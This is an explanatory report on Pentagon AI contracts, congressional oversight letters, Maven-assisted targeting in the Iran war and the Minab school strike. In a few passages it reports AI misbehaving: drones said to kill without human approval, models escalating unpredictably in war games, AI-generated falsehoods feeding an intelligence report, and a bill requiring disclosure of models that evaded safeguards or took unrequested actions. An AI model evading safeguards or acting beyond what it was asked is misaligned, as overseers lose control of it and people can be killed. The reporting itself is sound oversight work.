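The evidence about the selection process was stronger for xAI than it is for Reflection, because a former official had described xAI as a late addition. That description did not prove favoritism, since the Pentagon may have decided late that it wanted a fourth supplier, and xAI had a public model that officials could test, which Reflection did not have in May 2026.

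Michael had a separate conflict of interest. He held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock when the Pentagon made the award, and later sold it at a $24 million profit after the Office of Government Ethics ordered him to divest. These figures come from a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released in August, which cites his financial disclosure and a report in The Guardian. The letter says Michael was responsible for the Pentagon's AI portfolio, but it gives no evidence that he chose xAI or did so for personal gain. The contract was initially worth only $2 million, so it probably explains little of his profit. Even so, a senior official owning shares in a supplier is a more direct conflict than the president's son having an interest in a fund that owns part of one.

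### The request to the inspector general

That letter, dated August 4, 2026, was a request to Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general. Warren signed it with Senators Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Duckworth and Representative Robert Garcia, all Democrats. They cited the Washington Post's finding that companies with investment from Trump's sons had received $3.2 billion in federal contracts, loans and investments.

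The lawmakers asked Moring to identify every Pentagon award since January 2025 to a company affiliated with the Trump family. They also asked whether officials had broken any rules or given outside investors information before it was public. Reflection is not among the 14 concerns they listed, but their request for a comprehensive review could cover it.

The list mixes strong and weak cases. Navarro's reported intervention for Vulcan is evidence about how officials reached a decision. The case of PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, is weaker because it had worked with an Air Force laboratory since 2022 and won a $10.8 million Pentagon contract five months before 1789 invested. Several other items concern the business ties of Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg, not those of the Trump family.

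The totals are also weak evidence of favoritism on their own. In October, ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) counted more than $6 billion in active or promised government contracts for defense companies after the sons invested in them. Much of that involves Anduril, a military technology company that has won federal contracts since 2019. An investor who buys into successful defense companies will often see them win more contracts, with or without political help.

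The lawmakers also asked Moring to assess proposals for stricter ethics rules in the annual defense bill. One would require a code of conduct for staff at the Pentagon's investment offices. The Senate Armed Services Committee had considered barring one of those offices, the Office of Strategic Capital, from buying shares in companies partly owned by senior officials or their families. It is unclear whether either measure would have applied to Reflection, because the Pentagon announced an agreement to use the company's technology, not an investment in it.

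Moring had declined several earlier requests from the same lawmakers' offices, including one about the Qatari jet that Trump accepted for use as Air Force One. But by November 21 the inspector general was auditing awards to defense technology startups, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks After Trump Sons-Linked Firms Secured $3.2B* (2026). It is unclear whether the audit includes Reflection, and there were no public findings by early December.

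## How does the military use these systems, and what checks exist?

Public evidence only partly answers Warren's questions to Hegseth about targeting, human oversight and testing. The Pentagon has published far more about how many people use its AI than about how well the AI works, and most of its figures cover office work on an unclassified platform. Her targeting questions are mainly about another system, Palantir's Maven, which US forces used in the war on Iran.

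### Office work on GenAI.mil

Vincent reported that the Pentagon intended GenAI.mil, its platform of commercial chatbots for unclassified work, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The 1.3 million users the Pentagon announced on May 1 were about two-fifths of that number. They entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, an average of between 15 and 75 each, or at most about four a week. Some people probably used it much more than others, but the Pentagon gave no breakdown.

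The Pentagon also did not say how often the answers were correct or whether they saved time. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, but such a rule raises the number of users whether or not the AI helps. Work that took another official four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, partly because GenAI.mil did not connect to email or let the official build agents. Access to agent-building may vary, since a Pentagon team was teaching sailors to build agents in July.

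Google's Gemini probably accounts for nearly all of the May figure, because ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform only on August 31. The Pentagon described its version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy work, such as filling out travel forms, in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Mistakes in desk work can still have military consequences. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a report about an intelligence analysis that a person wrote using false claims from an AI model. Requiring a person to approve the final product doesn't help much if that person has already accepted the model's mistake.

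### How Maven proposes a target

The Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps staff turn it into a list of targets. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS notes that the military built Maven for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones at once.

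The details of the wartime version are secret, but the basic sequence is public. Suppose a satellite photographs a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. Maven brings in the image along with drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and existing intelligence files. Image-recognition software marks the truck as a possible launcher and records its location. This software is separate from the language models covered by the May 1 agreements.

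Maven then shows the truck on a map beside whatever else the military knows about the place. A language model can search the reports and summarize them for an analyst. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

The analyst examines the evidence and decides whether to nominate the truck as a target. Maven can help rank it against other targets and suggest which aircraft or missile could reach it. Other staff check the intelligence, estimate the danger to civilians and get legal advice. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, analysts should assess what it hit.

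People make at least two important decisions, nominating the target and approving the attack, but they mostly see what the software has selected. They may never look at an image that the software did not flag. If an intelligence file describes a building wrongly, the error can pass through every later step.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited after the war began. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures.

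Those numbers are also less relevant to fixed targets such as headquarters and barracks. The military often has their coordinates in a database years before a war, so software doesn't have to spot them in a new photograph. The danger is that a building's use has changed since someone recorded its coordinates.

### Maven in the war on Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the US campaign, including 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defense sites.

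The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that to check each one, because many teams worked at once and planners had prepared some targets over several years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war, which would have left much less time to review those locations.

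The military sees the speed as an advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the military's claim that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Speed matters when the target is a missile launcher that will move or fire within minutes. In principle, staff could also use the time saved to check for civilians.

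Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the opposite was happening. Operators had very little time to confirm that a target was a legitimate military one, he said, so mistakes would follow. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to a congressional human rights commission in September. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In her view, the person pressing it also needs enough information, enough time and the ability to challenge the recommendation.

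Her test is more useful than asking whether a human is "in the loop". The military often has time to apply it, because a building can usually be struck an hour later. By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, so the military would have lost little by spending longer on each remaining building.

The military has used several language models in this work. Claude reportedly ran in Maven when the war began. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centers in court, the government said it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran. Michael said that Maven had moved off Claude months before September and that its users had ChatGPT and Grok by then. No official has said publicly what any of these models contributed to a particular strike.

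### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Early reports put the death toll at 165 to about 180. Many described the school as a girls' school, though the prosecutor's count includes 73 boys.

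Trump at first blamed Iran. Within two weeks, The New York Times reported a preliminary US finding that Central Command had used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, later reported that the military had overlooked a note identifying the site as a school. A Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson said the agency's analysts did thorough work but did not directly address the flaws in its databases.

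AI's role is the most disputed part of the Iranian school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who attributed the error to people, and it called the first speculation about AI wrong. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says that Bloomberg later, in September, cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates the officials' account, because they named AI as one cause among several.

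Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

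Nearly all of these accounts could be true together. The database may have described the school as military, Maven may have recommended it on that basis, and people may have approved the strike without finding the note or looking at a recent image. Maven would then have worked as designed with bad data, and the people would have trusted it too much. But if Maven showed them an entry that was ten years out of date without warning them about its age, the design would also be flawed, and Palantir's denial would be harder to accept.

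More AI might have helped. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. This could have caught the error at Minab only if the public map showed the school and someone had time to act on the alert.

The strike also shows a limit of the contract terms that Anthropic and OpenAI fought over. If a person approved the strike, neither Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons nor OpenAI's weaker clause would have prevented it. A contract would have to set conditions on the software's recommendations, for example by requiring a recent image or a second source before the software can recommend a building as a target.

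### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after its preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). It assigned the investigation to an officer from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said that the officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. On May 19, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

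On July 13, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg wrote that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November 3 elections. The Pentagon had still not released it on November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared.

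The Pentagon had some reason for delay because investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to the crews who fired the missiles. Those interviews are a better explanation for a delay of months than for waiting for an election. The military also had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school, according to a US official quoted in an Associated Press article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

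In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The Pentagon's findings would be the best evidence for or against the mission's conclusion, and might also show how people check what the software proposes, which Warren asked about.

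### The report on fully autonomous drones

The New York Times report that Biddle cited, published on August 24, describes Russia's use of fully autonomous drones with NVIDIA chips in a July attack that killed three people, according to the introduction to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026). The report therefore does not show how the Pentagon uses what NVIDIA supplies under its May 1 agreement.

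Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones around mid-2024. A Ukrainian drone developer said that a swarm of ten drones cut its communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human approval. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the account, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). According to the same article, current US practice allows AI to find and rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to attack.

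People also use the term "fully autonomous" loosely. In one paper, CSIS wrote that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that does everything by itself, but later wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems.

These cases are evidence of pressure on US policy. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders could gradually see removing people from decisions as a practical necessity, before anyone formally approves it. Drones without a data link may also leave no video or operator log, so investigators would have less evidence than they have for Minab.

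### How does the Pentagon describe its safeguards?

The Pentagon's main assurance is that people remain responsible for the use of force under Directive 3000.09 and the law of war. Asked about Minab in March, Hegseth said that "we never target civilians". Nobody has shown that US forces knowingly aimed at pupils, but his statement is about intent, and Warren asked how the military catches mistakes.

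Trump's June memorandum goes further. According to CSIS, it makes every level of command accountable for AI and requires the systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. This sensible standard would apply to software like Maven as well as to weapons. But to meet it, the military needs staff to test the systems before a war and measure the harm afterwards, and Hegseth has cut the offices that do much of this work.

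### Testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major military systems and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether the weapon worked. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require.

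The military services and the Pentagon's AI office still run their own tests of the models, but the cut leaves fewer independent people to check those tests just as the military is adopting far more AI. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models adds to the pressure on those reviewers.

Hegseth has also suggested testing autonomous weapons on battlefields whenever feasible, according to *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026). Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, told Turse that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would remove badly needed oversight by deploying untested weapons. Battlefield testing reveals problems that a test range cannot, such as how an enemy adapts, but failures can harm people nearby. CSIS also wants the US military to experiment quickly, since Russia learns from every engagement, but recommends starting in training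 and exercises.

Michael has partly answered Warren's question about how the Pentagon chooses among models. In September he said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both". He added that each model's strengths depended on the mission, and argued that relying on one model was a mistake because its developer might fall behind. That is a good reason to have several, but neither users' preferences nor a model's speed shows which model makes fewer errors.

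The Pentagon has published little testing of language models for military work. In January 2025, its AI office described a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on medical tasks, such as summarizing patients' notes. They found more than 800 possible weaknesses or biases. The pilot shows that the Pentagon can run such tests and publish a summary without revealing secrets, but the Pentagon has released nothing comparable for intelligence analysis or targeting.

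Researchers outside the government have mostly tested models in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) put five models in charge of simulated countries and found that all of them sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones. The games also tested decisions about war and peace, which have little to do with whether a model can tell that a database entry is out of date.

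### Who looks for civilian harm?

The Pentagon's policy on civilian harm is Instruction 3000.17, which it issued in December 2023 after years of controversy over deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. The instruction directs commanders to consider civilians when they plan, to reduce the risk of misidentifying targets, and to investigate and respond when an attack may have harmed civilians. A center for civilian protection and specialists at military headquarters were supposed to help them.

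Hegseth's Pentagon began dismantling this system in 2025, and the officials Bloomberg cited on Minab listed staffing cuts among the causes. Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth, and it notes that the strike came after Hegseth moved to repeal the civilian protection requirements, according to Crust News. It is unclear how much of the instruction commanders still follow.

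More staff might not have saved the school. The specialists advised commanders but did not approve each strike, and the database had been wrong for years, including before the cuts. But their job involved checks such as whether civilians use a building beside a military compound, and those checks become more important when software proposes targets faster than before.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian deaths and that AI can speed up the same type of error. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. The Pentagon could require these features in its contracts without giving a company any say over operations, which would avoid Michael's main objection to Anthropic's limits.

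Lewis says the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. In July, CNN reported that the military had never ordered the standard intelligence review of the Minab strike. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and kept others from examining what happened.

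## Did anyone answer, and what can Congress compel?

By early December, more than four months after Warren's deadline, neither Hegseth nor any of the seven companies had publicly replied to her July letters. They may have replied privately. Discussing Warren's xAI letter in 2025, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it replies directly to the author. The companies also have little reason to publish what they tell a senator about a customer that values secrecy.

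Warren could publish any replies herself. She would have had good reason to publicize a full answer, and also a flat refusal, which would have supported her complaint about secrecy. So if anyone did write back, the reply was probably evasive, confidential or classified. Anyone can request Hegseth's reply, if there is one, from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The act does not cover Congress or private companies, so outsiders cannot use it to get a company's letter to Warren.

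### Warren's earlier letters

Warren had written to Hegseth about the Pentagon's AI suppliers at least four times before July.

| Date | Subject | Deadline | What followed in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Competition among AI suppliers; protection of government data | June 9 | No known reply; the Pentagon signed four developers that summer |
| September 10, 2025 | xAI's prototype contract | Not known | No known reply; xAI kept the contract |
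| March 16, 2026 | xAI's Grok on classified networks | Not known | No known reply; the May 1 agreements included xAI's parent, SpaceX |
| March 23, 2026 | Anthropic's designation; OpenAI's contract (with a separate letter to Altman) | April 6 | In July, Warren wrote that the Pentagon had still given no details of its contracts |

In the first letter, Warren wanted the Pentagon to "encourage competition" when it bought AI, Reuters reported. She also asked how it would stop companies from illegally training their commercial models on government data. She warned that dependence on one supplier can raise costs and entrench the biggest companies, MeriTalk reported.

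A year later, the Pentagon used much the same argument to justify the May 1 agreements. It probably did not get the idea from Warren, since Michael says it came from his alarm about relying on Anthropic. But Warren and the Pentagon evidently agree that the military needs several suppliers, and disagree about the terms. The eight suppliers were also not all new to the Pentagon. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon had shared a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract since December 2022.

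The Grok letter focused more on security than on civil liberties. In *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), Warren's office cited reports that the Pentagon had ignored concerns from several federal agencies, including the NSA. Warren (2026) also noted in the letter that Grok users' conversations had turned up on Google the year before. The Pentagon went ahead with Grok's classified access despite these concerns.

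A week after the Grok letter, Warren's office announced the letters to Hegseth and Altman as an investigation, in *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026). A single senator's use of the word "investigation" has no legal effect. Warren argued that Hegseth could have ended Anthropic's contract, or kept Claude for unclassified work, without designating the company a security risk.

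Anthropic's lawsuit in California did more to explain the designation than anything Hegseth is known to have sent Warren, because it forced the government to defend its reasons before a judge. Anthropic could sue because the designation had harmed it, a claim Warren could not make.

### Other lawmakers' requests

Senator Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote to six companies on March 25 and gave them nine days to answer. Some of their nine questions, which Warner's office published in full, went further than Warren's. The senators asked whether the companies had trained or tested models for autonomous killing without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans, and requested the results. They also let the companies send classified answers by courier.

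Their most practical question was how an engineer with a security clearance could warn executives without one. If an OpenAI engineer working at a military command saw the phone search in the naval base example, secrecy rules might bar the engineer from telling Altman about it. OpenAI's right to end the contract would then be of little use, because the executives who could exercise it would not know they had a reason to.

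They also asked whether contracts protected against bulk surveillance "in violation of the law", a question that was easier to evade. A company could say yes and cite the Fourth Amendment without mentioning purchased data that the Pentagon considers legal to analyze. It is unclear whether any of the six companies replied.

In September, three senators asked for investigations of reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They warned that unreliable data and AI-generated falsehoods could lead to lethal mistakes. The senators, all Democrats, were concerned that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. Such an investigation would be relevant to Warren's question about how the Pentagon checks targeting information,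 but not to her questions about contracts.

In October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked Trump for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on subjects including contracts with AI vendors, the retention of chatbot records, and past incidents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They cited a report that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok in the Oval Office and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to Maduro's capture.

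Raskin and Garcia also cited the Minab school strike, writing that Americans had a right to know if the military had killed children on a chatbot's "faulty advice". They were right to leave the question open, since there is no public evidence that a chatbot proposed the school as a target. Their request was mainly about AI use in the White House, so even a full briefing might have left out the May 1 agreements. It is unclear whether the White House gave a briefing.

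### Why a letter binds nobody

The Constitution gives the House and the Senate the power to investigate, and each chamber delegates that power to its committees. Individual members cannot use it on their own. In 2017 the Justice Department advised agencies that even the senior minority member of a committee cannot conduct oversight without the committee's authorization. Agencies often answer individual members anyway, because those members vote on their budgets and nominees, but the agencies decide what to say.

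A 1928 law provides one partial exception. It lets any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, or any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, require an executive agency to hand over information within their committee's jurisdiction. Courts have never settled whether members can enforce such a demand, and the law does not apply to companies. Warren is not on the Senate committee, but five colleagues who are could have used the law to request the contracts from Hegseth, which would have given the request more legal weight.

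Warren's letters still put precise questions on the record, which a committee can adopt later. A false answer could be a crime, though silence is not. The letters also gave other lawmakers and reporters a list of what was missing.

### How a committee compels an answer

If the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted Google's classified agreement, it could try to subpoena the document. Senate Rule XXVI authorizes committees and subcommittees to subpoena documents and witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. After the committee authorized the subpoena, someone would sign it and then deliver it to Google, separate steps that the Congressional Research Service (2018) calls "issuing" and "serving".

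The main political hurdle to a subpoena is getting it authorized. Most Senate committees let the chair and the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, authorize one together. If they disagree, the majority can usually authorize it by a vote. Republicans held the majority in 2026, so Warren needed their help to subpoena anyone.

Google might comply at that point, because a subpoena would give it a respectable reason to show Congress a contract the Pentagon wanted to keep private. If it refused, the full Senate could ask the Justice Department to prosecute its executives for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in jail. But the Justice Department answers to Trump and might not want to punish a company for protecting the Pentagon's secrets.

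The Senate could instead ask a federal court to order Google to comply. It did this when a subcommittee investigating sex trafficking wanted records from the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website. The subcommittee issued its subpoena in October 2015, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. A vote on military AI would be closer. Opponents can filibuster the resolution to sue, so the majority would probably need 60 votes.

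Congress would have a harder time compelling Hegseth than Google. The statute that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas does not apply to executive branch officials who withhold information on the government's behalf with the administration's approval. The House has sued such officials without a special statute, but the process has been slow. It subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

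The administration could also try to stop a willing company from giving Congress documents. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, citing national security. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to rule for either side and pushed them to negotiate, which they eventually did. The Pentagon could try the same thing if Google agreed to hand over its contract, and the result would likely be another compromise, such as letting a few members read the document without keeping a copy.

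Congress can also press Hegseth without going to court. It can withhold money, as it did in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. The Senate can also delay nominees, and its Armed Services Committee considered three for senior Navy posts in November alone. Such pressure can work faster than a lawsuit, and it suits a request for documents because everyone can tell whether the Pentagon has delivered them.

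### Are the contracts too secret for Congress?

The contracts' secrecy justifies controlling how Congress sees them, but not withholding them altogether. Members of Congress can access classified information by virtue of their office, without security clearances. Their staff need clearances, and the armed services committees have cleared staff and secure rooms. The Pentagon could send the unclassified terms to Warren's office and let committee members read any classified annexes in a secure room.

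Companies' trade secrets are an even weaker obstacle. Federal law punishes officials who disclose them without authorization, but committees regularly receive confidential business information, and a contract's confidentiality clause cannot override a valid subpoena. The main limit on Warren would be how she could use the text afterwards. If she read in a secure room that a company had allowed its model to analyze purchased data, she could vote based on what she had learned but might not be able to explain her vote.

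### Why a lawsuit by reporters produced text

The Intercept has made more of the contracts public than any senator is known to have. Biddle and his colleagues had no power to question Hegseth, but the Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a legal right to an agency's records. If the agency refuses or stalls, the requester can sue without first winning a committee vote, and a judge can order the agency to search for the records and justify each redaction.

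The act has nine exemptions, including ones for classified information and companies' confidential business information. They account for much of the blacked-out text in the 400 pages. For example, the government could lawfully withhold the contents of OpenAI's "System Oversight" section from The Intercept if it proved that an exemption covered them.

The exemptions do not let agencies withhold information from Congress, but the Justice Department interprets "Congress" here as the two chambers and their committees, not individual members. By that interpretation, Warren has the same legal right to the contracts as a reporter. She could file a request under the act and, after some delay, would probably receive the same redacted pages. A committee could use those pages to identify which passages it needs, then demand the unredacted versions.

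### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus's *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). That should give them a majority on every committee and the votes to authorize subpoenas. They would still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and enforce a subpoena in court.

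Warren will probably not lead the Armed Services Committee. Seniority has historically counted most when Democrats choose chairs, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The committee's January 2025 membership list, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), lists Jack Reed of Rhode Island first among the Democrats and Warren eighth. Reed is therefore the most likely chair, and Warren would have to persuade him and the committee's other Democrats that the contracts are worth a subpoena.

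Warren may chair a subcommittee. She was the ranking member of the Personnel subcommittee in 2026 and had chaired it before. But AI contracts fit better with the Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee, where POPVOX's *Armed Services* lists Elissa Slotkin of Michigan as the senior Democrat. Slotkin signed Warner's March letters, which asked the companies similar questions.

Warren's greatest formal power will probably come from the Banking Committee, where she was the ranking member in 2026. If she became chair, she could call hearings and set the committee's agenda, but under the current rules she would still need a vote or the ranking Republican's agreement to issue a subpoena. The committee does not oversee Pentagon contracts, but it does handle the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Warren could investigate that threat there and propose changes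 to the act.

Warren will also chair the Democratic Steering Committee. This is a party post in the Senate leadership, so it brings influence but no subpoenas.

The contracts may come out sooner through the House, where most committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) expects Garcia to chair the Oversight Committee. Unless the committee changes its rules in January, its chair only has to consult the ranking member before turning a voluntary request into a subpoena. Garcia worked with Warren on the August request to the Pentagon's inspector general. If he used subpoenas to pursue her eleven questions to the companies, a company that had ignored her in July would face a legal demand for much the same documents.

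Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has a more direct claim to the subject. In the *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress*, which the committee's Democrats published in 2026, he promised to examine contracts awarded to private companies and "sweetheart deals and favoritism". He also wants to bring back a subcommittee for investigations and have senior Pentagon officials testify more often in public. Smith did not mention AI, and the war on Iran came first on his list. The choice of Reflection fits his stated priorities better than the wording of a surveillance clause does.

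### The bill on reporting by AI contractors

A committee can find out what a contract says, but only legislation can change what the law allows or require regular reports. One bill would require the largest AI contractors to report on their security to the Pentagon. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed it in the fall of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described its terms:

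- The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules, which would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.
- Those companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovering it.
- They would have seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior, counting from when they found that it was material.
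- At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

The companies would also have to disclose who can access their models' parameters, and whether a model had evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody had asked for. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Banks emphasized insider threats and foreign theft, and the bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is closer to his purpose.

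This would help the Pentagon answer Warren's last two questions to Hegseth, about how it chooses among models and compares them, because it would know more about each model's failures. It would not answer her questions about surveillance or weapons. If the Pentagon used a model to search Americans' phone records, and the model worked properly, the company might have nothing to report. The information would also go from the companies to the Pentagon, while Warren's complaint is that the Pentagon does not share enough with Congress.

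Which companies must report could depend heavily on whether the $100 million threshold applies to a contract's maximum value or to the money committed. The four prototype contracts were each worth up to $200 million, so a threshold based on maximum value would cover those companies from the start. If only committed money counts, some might not be covered for years, since the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. The Pentagon has published no values for the May 1 agreements, so outsiders can't tell which of the eight companies would have to report.

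There was no sign by early December that the Senate had voted on the bill. It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, but Banks and Gillibrand can introduce it again. Support from both parties improves its chances.

### Bills on surveillance and autonomous weapons

The most relevant proposal on surveillance, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, predates the dispute with Anthropic. It would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records, including location data, that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, so supporters would have to start again in a new Congress.

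Warren has instead tried to limit what data brokers can sell. In December 2024 she and three other senators reintroduced the Health and Location Data Protection Act, which would have banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Her narrower 2023 bill, which had two Republican sponsors, Bill Cassidy and Marco Rubio, would have stopped brokers from selling lists of military personnel to adversaries such as China and Russia.

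The military argument may be the one that wins votes. In May 2026, Warren, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, released information confirming that foreign adversaries use commercial location data to target American troops in war zones. The Pentagon, which has an interest in buying this data, therefore also has an interest in keeping it off the market.

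Either approach to purchased data would answer Warren's questions about it and also restrict how the suppliers' models can be used, because any new legal prohibition automatically applies under an "any lawful use" contract. If Congress banned intelligence agencies from buying location data, the first step in the naval base example would be illegal whichever of the eight companies supplied the AI, and nobody would have to renegotiate a contract. Such a law would be the most constructive reply to Michael's argument that elected lawmakers should set the rules.

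On weapons, Congress has mostly asked for information so far. A law from December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report each year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The reports go to the congressional defense committees, so Warren may already have access to part of the answer to her question about AI operating without human control. But they may not cover software that suggests targets to people, which is what the military used in Iran.

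The Senate panel's rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which the Arms Control Association reported on, could go further by writing limits into law. Hegseth could not then loosen them by rewriting Directive 3000.09. But a panel's approval is an early step, and both chambers would have to pass the same text.

### The defense authorization act for fiscal 2027

The annual defense authorization act is the most likely way for any of these limits to become law. It sets military policy and authorizes spending, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. A president who wants to block one provision has to veto the whole act. Trump vetoed the act in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto within days.

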